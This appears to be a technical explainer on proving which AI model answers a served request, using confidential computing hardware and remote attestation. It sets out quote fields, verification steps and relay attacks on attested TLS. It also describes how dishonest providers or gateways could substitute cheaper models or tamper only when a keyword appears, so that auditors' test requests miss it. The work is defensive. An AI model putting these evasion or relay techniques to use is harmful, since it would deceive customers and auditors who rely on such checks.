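# Verifying which AI model answers a request with confidential computing and remote attestation, and what it costs

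## What has to be proved about a served request, and with what hardware

Most people who use a large language model send their requests to a company that runs the model on its own servers. Confidential computing is a group of hardware features in recent server processors and GPUs that let a program run on someone else's machine without the machine's operator being able to read or change its memory. The protected region is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software a TEE loaded, and remote attestation is how a distant party obtains and checks that statement. Customers of an AI service can use it to find out which model answered them, which they cannot reliably tell from the answer.

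(The word "attestation" has a looser meaning in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A hardware signature covers none of those.)

### One request and four claims

A translation firm might pay a reseller for answers from Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. The firm's program sends a contract clause, the model's name and a few settings. It receives the clause in French, and the firm is later billed for using Qwen3.8-27B. Nothing in the reply shows that this model produced the text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the same problem. Users cannot check whether the named model responded or a routing service substituted another to save money, or whether an attacker altered the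 text on its way back.

The firm might want proof of any of these:

1. The weights, meaning the numbers learned in training, were those of Qwen3.8-27B, in the exact release the firm chose.
2. The code that ran them was the serving software the provider says it uses, with nothing added.
3. The settings were the agreed ones. These include the temperature (how freely the software picks among likely next words), the numerical precision, and the system prompt, a block of instructions that a provider places ahead of the customer's text.
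4. Nobody between the firm and the model changed the prompt on the way in or the answer on the way out.

Grace Kind's blog post on verifiable inference lists the input, parameters, model and output as the things to verify. It leaves out the serving code, which matters for TEEs because the hardware measures code directly but weights only if someone sets that up.

Providers that serve a different model from the one requested do so mostly to save money. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.8-27B fill 54 GB of GPU memory. At 4 bits they fill 13.5 GB, which leaves room on the same GPU to serve more customers. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization, and it shifts the model's answers slightly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible substitutes: a quantized version, a smaller model of the same family, a fine-tuned variant, and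 a model from another family. It adds that a provider under heavy load may send requests to whichever variant has spare capacity. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, covers providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which cannot be detected from a single reply. Substitution can also happen when a reseller buys the answer from a third company, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) points out that such companies often face no strict vetting.

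A slightly worse translation costs the firm a little money, but a researcher could end up publishing scores for a model that the server never ran, which is worse. Auditors have a related worry, which the AI safety organisation FAR.AI says came up at the *AViD Workshop 2026*. The running model may be a modified version of the one that outside parties evaluated, in which case the evaluation no longer applies.

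The claim about settings needs its own proof because providers with the right weights can still run them with very different settings. *API-TAIL* classified 36 endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it through the reseller OpenRouter. Ten of them served weights at roughly 4 bits, documented adding their own system prompt, or ignored the temperature the customer requested. One model developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which discourages words the text has already used. A customer there gets the right weights but a different distribution of answers than a local copy on default settings would give.

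Asking a model to identify itself is not a reliable check. Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a system prompt stating that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, which made their answers to identity questions much less accurate. Even without that prompt, questions about parameter count or quantization succeeded less than 5% of the time. Statistical tests over many answers can do better, but they provide only probabilistic evidence about an endpoint and cannot prove which model answered a particular request.

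### How the model computes an answer

Serving software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The GPU passes them through the model's layers, each a set of matrix multiplications with the weights, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The first pass, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once and keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. It accounts for most of the wait before the first word appears. Decode then produces the rest of the answer one token per step, and each step has to read all the weights from GPU memory again, which is 54 GB in the firm's case. Providers therefore batch requests, running many customers' requests through each layer together so that they share one reading of the weights. Each customer waits a little longer for the next token, but the machine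 produces more tokens per second overall (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference*). Between steps, the server keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them.

Decode also requires frequent communication between the CPU and the GPU, because at each step the CPU sends a series of small commands telling the GPU which operations to run. The stripped-down 36-layer decoder that Asad and Grunseid (2026) built for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* needs about 181 of these commands per step, unless the software records them once and replays them as a single unit, called a CUDA graph. This traffic affects the overhead of confidential computing because a protected GPU encrypts it.

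### Memory that the operator cannot reach

All of this arithmetic works on unencrypted numbers, so anyone with read access to the machine's memory can see the prompt, and write access is enough to change the model. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Chrapek and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 10,000 times, and *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential AI serving, cites a GPU system of this kind that produces about 0.2 tokens per second. For a large model, the practical course is therefore to compute on unencrypted data and restrict access to it.

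On an ordinary server, the operating system can read everything, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones. A TEE uses hardware to stop both from reading a protected region of memory. The processor encrypts that region with a key that exists only inside the chip and only for that run, and decrypts data as it fetches it, so a technician who copies the memory gets ciphertext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds that the hardware switches off debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces, which would let an operator watch or steer the program.

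A TEE can protect a single process or a whole virtual machine. An enclave, as in Intel's SGX, protects one process. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 in an enclave using Gramine, a thin layer that stands in for the operating system, and a manifest file that lists the program to run and its trusted files. A confidential VM, as in Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine running ordinary Linux. Complex AI software runs there with little or no change, and Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to work with. However, the customer has to rely on an entire operating system and its background services, and whoever sets up the machine has to handle jobs that Gramine does by itself, such as protecting the files on disk.

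Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together the design of NVIDIA's GPU protection by intercepting the traffic between its drivers and an H100. They write in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the protection "cannot operate independently" and must sit beside a confidential VM. Data reach the GPU over PCIe, a link on which the host can listen and interfere. With the GPU in confidential-computing mode (CC mode), the NVIDIA driver inside the confidential VM agrees on session keys with the GPU at start-up. The driver encrypts what it sends and leaves it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches and decrypts the data, then computes on them unencrypted in its own memory. If the VM were unprotected, the operator could read the prompt before the driver encrypted it, or take the keys. The VM also holds the privileges to configure the GPU, so whoever controls the VM can undo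 the GPU's protection.

This follows from NVIDIA's design and isn't true of every possible design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative that needs only one TEE, because only the accelerator holds the decryption key and the CPU passes on ciphertext it cannot read.

The sources disagree on whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid, writing about the newer Blackwell GPUs, describe data as encrypted both there and on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Gu and colleagues describe plaintext in the H100's memory, with a firewall that blocks the host from reading it. Their threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package and probe that memory. In either case, someone with ordinary control of the host cannot read the data.

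### A quote, worked through

The translation firm cannot tell from isolation alone what software is running. Suppose the reseller builds a disk image with Linux, the serving program and a start-up script, and publishes the source code and the image's hash, which begins with a41f. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing one byte of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one.

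1. The machine starts a confidential VM from the image. The hardware hashes what it loads and stores the result where the operator cannot alter it. This is the measurement, a41f.
2. Software inside the VM creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in protected memory.
3. The firm's program sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, say 9920.
4. The software inside passes the hardware a few bytes of its own choosing, in this case a hash of the nonce and the new public key. The hardware returns a quote, which holds a41f and those bytes, together with a signature.
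5. The firm checks the quote. If everything matches, it encrypts the contract clause to the public key and sends it.

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The firm uses a certificate chain to check that the key belongs to a real Intel chip. Intel uses its root key to sign a statement about an intermediate key, which is then used to sign a statement about the processor's key. The firm needs only the public root key in advance. The complete check also covers firmware versions and revoked keys.

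Each part blocks a different trick. If the reseller adds an instruction to the start-up script, a41f changes. If it replays an old quote, the nonce is wrong. If it relays a genuine quote from another machine but offers its own key, the key does not match the one in the quote. A quote from a simulated chip has no certificate leading back to Intel.

But a41f covers the disk image, which usually doesn't contain the 54 GB of weights. The machine downloads those separately. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) addresses this by writing the expected model revision and file hashes into the attested image. A loader compares the downloaded weights with those hashes before the serving program may open them, so a firm that accepts the measurement also accepts one specific set of weights. The same attestation covers the image's start-up commands, and therefore the settings fixed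 at launch. Settings such as temperature arrive with each request, so the firm depends on the request arriving unaltered and on the code applying them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) verifies the weights more directly by having the TEE hash them and sign the hash together with a nonce.

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In the example, it includes the processor and its firmware, the GPU, all the software in the image, and the firm's own checking program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the checking program, and the equally important point that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". The measurement a41f can be correct even if the image contains a line that sends every tenth request to a cheaper model, so somebody has to read the source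 and confirm that it builds to an image with that measurement.

### The parties and what each could do

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has standard terms for these arrangements. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, would call the protected machine the attester, the firm the relying party, and whatever compares the evidence with reference values such as a41f the verifier. A server with a GPU fits the paper's description of a composite device, because the CPU and GPU each produce evidence and one component collects it and sends it on. The paper also distinguishes trust, which is a choice somebody makes, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system that may inform the choice. An AI service involves at least six parties.

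| Party | What it controls | What it could do if dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The root key and the firmware | Sign a quote for software that no chip ever loaded |
| Cloud operator | The building, the host system and the hypervisor | Without a TEE, read and change everything; with one, still cut off service, watch the size and timing of traffic, or attack the hardware physically |
| Model provider | The weights, the image and the settings | Load other weights, add a hidden system prompt, or publish code with a back door |
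| Gateway | The connection between client and model server | Read prompts, rewrite answers, or send the request to another model |
| Client | Its own requests and its own checks | Pass off an invented answer as the provider's |
| Verifier | The verdict on the quote | Approve a bad quote, or one from firmware with known holes |

Xie and colleagues study gateways, services that take a customer's request, choose an account with some provider and forward it. The gateway ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it holds the whole conversation in plain text. It can change a shell command that a coding assistant is about to run on the customer's computer. It can also make such changes only when a certain keyword appears, so that an auditor's test requests reveal no tampering. The customer cannot tell the provider's exact answer from a substitute. Xie and colleagues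 distinguish this forwarding from model routing, where a component decides which model should answer. Even an honest service that uses model routing does not promise particular weights, and the customer would want proof of the choice as well.

One company often fills several roles, which weakens some of the checks. *OpenPcc* raises this objection to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, where Apple runs the service, designs the chips and certifies them. An insider at Apple could compromise both the service and the evidence for it. With Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, the company that signs the evidence is usually not the one that serves the model. The service can also do part of the verifier's job. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the attested service checks its own GPU before the model starts, and users check only the service. Users have less to check, but they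 must rely on the service's code to check the GPU correctly.

### Confidentiality is a different promise from identity

Companies that sell TEE-based AI mostly promise confidentiality, meaning that the operator cannot read the prompt. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere markets its service by saying that Cohere itself cannot see customers' data, and that it plans to publish the serving software so auditors can confirm that the software does not log, export or leak that data. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that Phala, NEAR AI and Venice use TEEs to stand out from other providers, and describes Phala's TEEs as evidence that it keeps no data. Anthropic, introducing its report with Pattern Labs, said it was interested in the technology for the security of its model weights and the privacy of its users.

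Model identity gets less attention. *OpenPcc* compares seven designs, including its own, on seven properties, such as encryption, data deletion, anonymity and remote attestation. The attestation property covers whether the machine runs the expected programs, but none of the seven covers whether those programs load the expected weights. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic report treats the ability to verify the workload as "optional" for a customer but requires it for the model's owner, whose weights are at risk.

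A service can therefore fully keep its promise of confidentiality and still serve the wrong model. In that report's reference design, the program inside the TEE is a generic loader that lets one image run many models. The loader's measurement is the same whether it has loaded Qwen3.8-27B or the older Qwen3.6-27B. The translation firm's contract stays secret, but the firm can't tell from that measurement alone which model translated it.

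An auditor who sends public test questions needs to know which weights answer them but doesn't need the questions kept secret. The cryptographic proofs that Anthropic is developing let a provider prove which model produced a response, but the provider sees the prompt when it computes the proof. With TEEs, however, proof of the model's identity depends on the same isolation that keeps prompts secret. If the operator could write to the machine's memory, it could let the loader check the right weights and then overwrite them.

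Customers of the largest platforms mostly cannot request such evidence yet. Google and Amazon rent out machines with TEEs, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not expose TEEs to customers who call a model. The survey rates attested inference as "near-term" and judges that providers could meet a legal requirement for it within two to three years by adapting hardware they already run. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

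## Checking the signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU

Some smaller services already give their customers this evidence. One is Cohere, which sells encrypted access to its own models and to open ones such as Qwen. The *Remote Attestation* page of its developer documentation describes what the customer's software checks before it sends a prompt.

The translation firm's quote, as described so far, held one measurement and a few free bytes. A real quote has about a dozen more fields, and a program that fails to check a critical one can approve a machine whose operator can read everything on it.

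### What the CPU signs

An Intel TDX quote consists of a short header, a body of 584 bytes and a signature. The manual for Intel's TDX attestation library lists the fields of the body. A client mainly needs these:

| Field | Bytes | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 | Security version numbers of the TDX firmware |
| MRSEAM | 48 | Hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs on the machine |
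| TDATTRIBUTES | 8 | Settings of this VM, including debug mode |
| MRTD | 48 | Hash of the VM's initial contents |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 each | Hashes added while the VM starts and runs |
| REPORTDATA | 64 | Bytes chosen by the software inside |

The hardware fills MRTD once, while it builds the VM. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains how its service uses the other four registers: RTMR0 covers the virtual firmware and its configuration, RTMR1 and RTMR2 cover the kernel and operating system, and RTMR3 covers the inference software. Software can change these four registers only by extending them, which replaces the old value with a hash of that value and the new item. A program that starts late cannot erase the record of what started before it, but it can add a false entry, so a correct RTMR3 is weak evidence unless the earlier registers match too. In the firm's example, a41f stood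 for all five registers together.

AMD's report, about 1 KB long, has a single measurement for the whole launch. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how a small separate processor on the AMD chip computes it one memory page at a time:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

Loading the same memory pages in a different order, or at different addresses, changes the final digest. In a typical set-up, the digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system in memory, the kernel's command line and the starting state of the CPU. It doesn't cover disks that the VM mounts later or code that it downloads. Cohere partly addresses this by putting a hash of the main file system in the kernel's command line, so changing any file in that file system changes a measured value.

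The AMD report also has 64 free bytes, named REPORT_DATA, and a field named HOST_DATA that the hypervisor fills at launch. Because the host is untrusted, the client compares HOST_DATA with an expected value and can detect a false one. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes one use of the field, in which the company's Contrast software stores the hash of a policy for the containers inside the VM.

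The cloud provider determines how much of the boot chain the CPU itself measures. On Microsoft's Azure, where Cohere runs its AMD machines, the AMD measurement covers only a layer of Azure firmware. That firmware runs a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most laptops. The virtual TPM records the kernel and everything loaded after it, then signs the record with keys that the AMD report authenticates. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a looser arrangement, in which the AMD report covers hardware and firmware, and a virtual TPM managed by Google provides the evidence about the boot loader and kernel. A customer who doesn't want to rely on the cloud operator would do better with Google's TDX machines, where the hardware registers hold measurements of the whole boot chain.

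### What the GPU signs

An NVIDIA GPU produces its own report. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the report contains 64 measurement records and data that identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. Each record contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives at start-up from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware.

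A client needs correct values to check the 64 hashes against, so NVIDIA publishes them. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* describes the format as a signed XML file that lists the SHA-384 hashes for one driver version or one VBIOS version. The checking program reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU's report, downloads the matching files, checks NVIDIA's signatures on them and compares each hash in the report with the published one.

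An old driver should still match its own old reference file, unless NVIDIA has revoked the certificate behind that file. A match means that nobody has modified the driver and firmware. A client that also wants recent versions has to set a minimum version itself. Cohere lists the driver and VBIOS versions as informational only.

None of the 64 records covers the serving program or the model.

### The checks in order

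The firm's program, or whatever service checks on its behalf, has to do the following before the contract clause leaves the firm's computer.

1. It sends a nonce. The quote has to contain this number, or a hash that includes it, which rules out a recording of an earlier quote.

2. It receives the CPU quote and the GPU report, and treats a missing GPU report as a failure. If the program carried on with the CPU quote alone, the GPU might be running with CC mode off. The host's administrators can then read and modify GPU memory, which holds the prompt and the weights.

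3. It checks the signatures and follows each certificate chain to the manufacturer. AMD's chain has three levels: a root key, a key for the processor family, and a key for the individual chip. On Intel machines, a special enclave outside the VM signs the quote with an attestation key, and a certificate for that processor leads from there to Intel's root. The GPU's chain has five certificates. In every case the program has to compare the root with a copy it already holds, because an attacker who supplies the chain can supply a false root as well. A program that skips this step will accept a quote that anyone typed up at home with a41f in the right place. (A key stolen from a genuine chip would still pass.)

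4. It checks for revocation. AMD and Intel publish lists of withdrawn certificates, and NVIDIA runs an online service that answers for one certificate at a time. Skipping the check means accepting keys that the manufacturer already knows to be compromised. An old list has the same effect, and here Intel's library can mislead a careless programmer: expired data doesn't cause an error by itself, only a non-zero value in a separate output.

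5. It checks the patch level, since known holes in old firmware can let the operator into a TEE whose quote is otherwise perfect. AMD derives the chip's signing key partly from the firmware version, so a machine on old firmware should be unable to sign as if it had the new one. The client then only needs to set a minimum version. Auditors of WhatsApp's private AI service found weaknesses in its handling of both patch levels and freshness.

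6. It checks that debug mode is off on both the CPU and the GPU. Debug mode lets the host inspect the VM. It is a setting of the VM and not part of its contents, so the same image gives the same measurement with debugging on, and a client that looks only at the measurement would miss it.

7. It compares the measurements with expected values. Steps 3 to 6 establish that the hardware is genuine, patched and closed to debuggers, and all of that can be true of a machine running a program the reseller wrote last night. This is the step that identifies the software. It identifies the weights only if the measured software fixes them.

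8. It confirms that the key it is about to encrypt to is the one in the quote. Otherwise every earlier result could be correct for a machine that the firm isn't talking to.

The order from step 3 onwards matters little, provided the prompt goes last.

Patch levels leave the most room for judgement. Intel's library returns one of eleven results when it checks a quote. One means that everything is in order, and three mean rejection because of an invalid signature, a revoked key, or an unspecified error. The client must decide whether to accept the other seven, which include out-of-date firmware, hardware settings that may expose the VM, and a VM that started before the latest patch and is still running. The function can return "success" for all seven, so a program that checks only the return value will accept them. Intel advises clients that want strict checking to accept a quote only if the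 function returns "success", no data has expired, and the result is the one that means everything is in order.

Cohere is less strict. On its TDX machines, out-of-date firmware triggers a warning but the connection goes ahead, and Cohere advises customers with sensitive work to review the relevant security notices. This is defensible because a new Intel patch could otherwise cut off every customer on the day of its release. But a warning in an automated system may go unread. The firm should probably decide in advance how many days of delay in firmware updates it will accept.

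AMD's report gives the client somewhat more information. Besides the version whose key signed the report, it includes the version now running, the lowest version to which the machine can be rolled back, and the version at launch. The newest report format also lists the mitigations active at launch and those active now. Asad and colleagues point out that a client can use this to tell a machine that has applied a fix from one that merely runs newer firmware.

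### Why a GPU report needs a CPU quote

If the reseller sends only a GPU report and it passes every check, the firm knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running in CC mode with unmodified firmware. It doesn't know what software is sending the GPU instructions, or whether the VM that first handles the prompt is protected.

Intel Trust Authority is an online service that checks quotes. Its documentation (Intel, 2026) describes a GPU on its own as an incomplete TEE and recommends checking both the CPU and the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of confidential VMs, also anchors trust in the CPU and has each machine include the GPU's evidence in a combined report.

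Collecting two valid documents isn't enough either, because they may come from different machines. A dishonest reseller could take the quote from a machine with an approved VM but no protected GPU, and the report from another with a protected GPU but no approved VM. Putting the client's nonce in both documents doesn't prevent this, because each machine will sign any nonce it receives.

One remedy is to include the GPU report in the CPU's signed evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which software in the VM obtains the signed GPU report and places it, with some details of the machine, in the free bytes of the TDX quote. There are only 64 of these bytes, so in practice the software would have to put a hash there. Intel's signature then covers the GPU report too. Prem, a company that sells confidential inference,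 links the two reports in the opposite direction. The challenge its client uses for the GPU depends on the CPU report, so that nobody can attach a GPU report made for another VM.

Both links depend on more than signatures. Someone could forward a challenge to a GPU in another building, and that GPU would sign it. To prevent this, the software in the VM has to send the challenge to the GPU it is actually using. The client knows that the software does this because the client has checked the software's measurement, which is another reason to check the CPU's evidence first.

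Larger models run on several GPUs, so the client needs a report from each one. Intel's service accepts up to eight reports in one request and returns a result for each GPU and one for the whole set. Prem's client rejects duplicate reports. Otherwise, an operator with only one protected GPU out of eight could submit that GPU's report eight times.

### Putting the connection's key in the quote

The firm connects to the reseller over TLS, the protocol web browsers use for secure connections. TLS encrypts the traffic and proves that the server holds the private key for a certificate in the reseller's name. Attestation proves that some machine runs the approved image. If the program performs the two checks separately, they don't prove that the server it is connected to is the machine running that image.

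A gateway can exploit this by accepting the firm's TLS connection under the reseller's name, forwarding the nonce to an honest TEE, and passing back the quote. The quote is genuine and fresh, so the firm sends its contract clause, and the gateway reads it. The gateway can then relay the clause to the honest TEE, so that the answer is right and nobody notices, or answer from a cheaper model.

Attested TLS is meant to prevent this. In its simplest version, the quote includes a hash of the server's TLS key, so the client can check it against the key it sees on the connection. A gateway that lacks the private key can't complete the connection with the attested key, and if it uses its own key instead, the check fails. For this reason, *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes designs that add only a nonce to the quote as weak.

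Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, analyse what an attacker still needs against such schemes. In slightly simplified form, let

- T be the means to pass the client's check of the server's name, usually the private key of its certificate;
- R be access to a running TEE that the client's policy accepts;
- B be a copy of the secret behind the attested key.

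The attack then succeeds in either of two cases:

T ∧ R ⇒ relay
T ∧ B ⇒ relay

The case with R also requires that the attacker can get the request out of that TEE or its surroundings. The case with B requires only an ordinary computer, not a TEE. Many designs use one long-lived key for both the server's name and the attestation. In those designs, whoever steals T also has B, so the attacker has to meet only one condition instead of two. The thief starts a new connection with his own session keys, signs it with the stolen key, and asks the honest service for a fresh quote whenever the client sends a nonce. That quote attests to the stolen key, which is the key the client expects.

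Opinions differ on how serious this is. According to *TEE Anchor*, the private key can leave a sound TEE only through a physical attack, so a design that binds the certificate is safe from relays until someone breaks the hardware. Gu, Chen and colleagues worry more that an attacker may gain control of a company's credentials and routing through its ordinary operations, without touching the TEE. Much depends on whether the key has ever existed outside the TEE. A key that the TEE generated and never exported is much harder to steal than the key for a company certificate that an administrator copied to forty servers.

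Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard in which the server sends attestation evidence in place of its usual certificate. The client learns what code the server runs but not whose server it is, and an attacker can divert the client to another server. This may be tolerable for the firm's question about the model if the other server runs the same image with the same weights. It is worse for the secrecy of the contract, because the other server could be in a building where the attacker can tamper with the hardware.

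In January 2026, Sardar and two other researchers took a related finding to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* reports that the researchers' formal analysis found relay attacks on every existing implementation that attests during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. These implementations include Cocos AI's own software, Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The flaw is listed in the public vulnerability database as CVE-2026-33697. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that it affects one way of tying attestation to a connection and leaves the hardware's guarantees intact. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the technical papers agree with him on this point.

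Newer proposals tie the evidence to one connection. In TLS 1.3, the client and server each pick a fresh secret, x and y, exchange gˣ and gʸ, and compute the shared value gˣʸ, from which they derive the encryption keys. TLSLatch, built by Gu, Chen and colleagues, attests that the server's gʸ for the current connection came from inside the TEE. A thief with the certificate's private key can't read the traffic because they don't know y. A small program on the client's side holds back outgoing data until the check has passed, and the applications at both ends need no changes. In tests on Hygon CSV, a Chinese confidential-VM platform, TLSLatch cut the time for a 1 KB request by 57% to 66% compared with an open-source gateway that wraps the connection in a second encrypted tunnel.

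An IETF working group named SEAT is considering two main proposals for a standard. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) would extend the handshake to carry evidence, so that a client can reject the server before the connection opens. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) would leave the handshake unchanged. After the connection opens, the client would send a request, and the server would reply with a certificate message that includes the evidence. Usama and Tiru (2026), who presented this approach to the group, explained that the reply's final check value depends on a secret from the current TLS session, so a reply made for one connection fails on another. This approach adds another exchange before the client can send anything sensitive. In September 2026, the group's document list, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*,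 showed that the group had formally adopted a paper on use cases and security goals, but neither protocol.

In Cohere's system, the customer's side encrypts each request separately from TLS, using the public key in the attestation evidence. A load balancer can therefore route the request but can't decrypt it, even if the TLS connection ends there.

### Who does the checking

Most firms won't write a program for the eight steps, but they can get the result in different ways. The IETF's attestation architecture names two of them. In the background-check model, the machine sends raw evidence to the client, which appraises it or has it appraised. In the passport model, the machine first sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed token, and presents that token to clients. Cohere uses both models, depending on the processor. In either case, the customer runs a small program, the Cohere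 OHTTP proxy, on its own side.

| | AMD SEV-SNP machines | Intel TDX machines |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Background check | Passport |
| Who appraises the CPU evidence | The proxy, on the customer's side | Intel Trust Authority |
| Who appraises the GPU evidence | NVIDIA's online service | NVIDIA's online service, through Intel's |
| What shows that it is fresh | The proxy's own nonce, new each time it fetches the key | Intel's nonce, and a token that expires within minutes |
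| Where the expected values come from | Signed policy files that the proxy downloads | A policy registered with Intel |

The background check gives the firm a direct answer to its own challenge. With the passport, the proxy never challenges the machine and relies on a token that may be a few minutes old. Those few minutes give an attacker little time, and the client doesn't have to handle AMD or Intel certificates.

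A customer of a TDX machine already relies on Intel's root key. Using Intel Trust Authority adds the risk that someone breaks into the online service or misuses it from inside. To address this risk, Intel offers Faithful Verification, in which the customer submits a token and receives SGX quotes for the programs that issued it. This check would expose a rogue administrator, but it can't protect against Intel itself, because Intel also signs the SGX quotes.

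Checking GPU evidence without relying on NVIDIA is harder. Intel's service forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, and if NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, even when the CPU evidence is valid. Intel now offers a program that lets a client check GPU evidence locally, but the program still fetches revocation status and reference values from NVIDIA, because only NVIDIA knows the correct hashes.

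The provider can also check the evidence itself, which is convenient but gives the customer the weakest proof. Google Cloud Attestation checks evidence from Google's own machines, and Google recommends it to customers whose "trust model allows it". Cohere's web app shows a green shield beside each encrypted model, but Cohere warns that nothing ties the shield to the customer's actual connection. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* also describes a hosted version of the proxy, which is only for demonstrations because the customer has to trust Cohere to run it.

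Even the customer's own check runs on software that somebody else wrote. Cohere supplies the proxy that decides which evidence is acceptable, and the default download is always the latest release. Cohere advises customers to fix a specific version in production so that updates arrive only when they choose. This is especially important for the proxy because a bad update could turn off a check without any visible change. Prem warns programmers about a similar problem in its documentation. One function in its library fetches the raw evidence and another verifies it, so a successful call to the first doesn't show that the evidence is valid.

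### A refused request

Suppose the firm checks the evidence itself. The reseller runs Qwen3.8-27B in a TDX machine with one NVIDIA GPU. Software in the VM fills the first 32 of the 64 free bytes with a hash of the nonce and the GPU report, and the last 32 with a hash of its public key. The firm's program writes this log, with invented values:

```
nonce                      9920... sent
evidence                   TDX quote and one GPU report received
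CPU certificates           end at stored Intel root, signature valid
GPU certificates           end at stored NVIDIA root, signature valid
revocation                 none revoked, all data current
CPU patch level            up to date
GPU driver                 590.48.01, meets minimum
debug mode                 off on CPU, off on GPU
MRTD, RTMR0 to RTMR3       all match published values
GPU measurements           match NVIDIA reference files
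REPORTDATA bytes 0-31      match nonce and GPU report
REPORTDATA bytes 32-63     FAILED: quote has 3e58..., offered key gives d07b...
decision                   connection closed, prompt not sent
```

Every line before the last check is true of a real machine running the approved image, and that machine holds the private key that goes with 3e58. Something between the machine and the firm, most likely a gateway, forwarded the nonce, returned the machine's genuine quote and substituted its own key. A program that skipped the last check would have encrypted the contract clause to the gateway, which could then have answered from any model.

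The firm can't tell from the log whether this was an attack. If the key is the one for the TLS connection, a company firewall that decrypts and re-encrypts employees' traffic produces the same mismatch. Other checks can also fail on machines that nobody has tampered with. Google Cloud lists a known fault in which a GPU's measurement record number 9 doesn't match its reference. The fix is to stop the VM completely and start it again, since a reboot from inside doesn't help. Prem's client reports a rejected password or an exhausted quota separately from failed attestation, so that users don't mistake an account problem for a break-in. The client also has a setting that turns attestation off, but a firm that uses it to get past a fault like Google's loses all eight checks.

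## Tying the evidence to one particular model

If the last check in that log had passed too, the firm would send the contract clause, although no line in the log concerns Qwen3.8-27B. The model is missing from the log because the hardware finishes its launch measurements before the weights arrive from a disk or the network.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the same limit for containers. In the company's clusters, one confidential VM hosts many containers, and the launch measurement can't include them if they are chosen later. Different sets of containers on the same machine therefore have the same attestation.

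So a reseller can boot the approved VM, attach a disk with a 4-bit copy of the model, and pass all eight checks.

### A digest that the loader must match

Most remedies start from a weights digest, a hash that identifies one exact set of weights. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes the most direct remedy, in which the measured image contains the digest and its loader accepts only weights that match it.

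Hashing requires reading the whole file at every start. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that hashing the 15 GB Llama-3.1-8B took about 27 seconds. At that speed, the firm's 54 GB file would take a little over a minute and a half.

If the loader hashes the file on disk and the serving program then opens the file again, the host can still swap the contents between the two reads, because it controls the disk. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference inside TEEs, rejects signed model files for this reason in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, because a signature authenticates the weights when it is checked, not when the server reads them. To prevent the swap, either the loader must hash a copy already in protected memory and the server must use that copy, or something must check every read.

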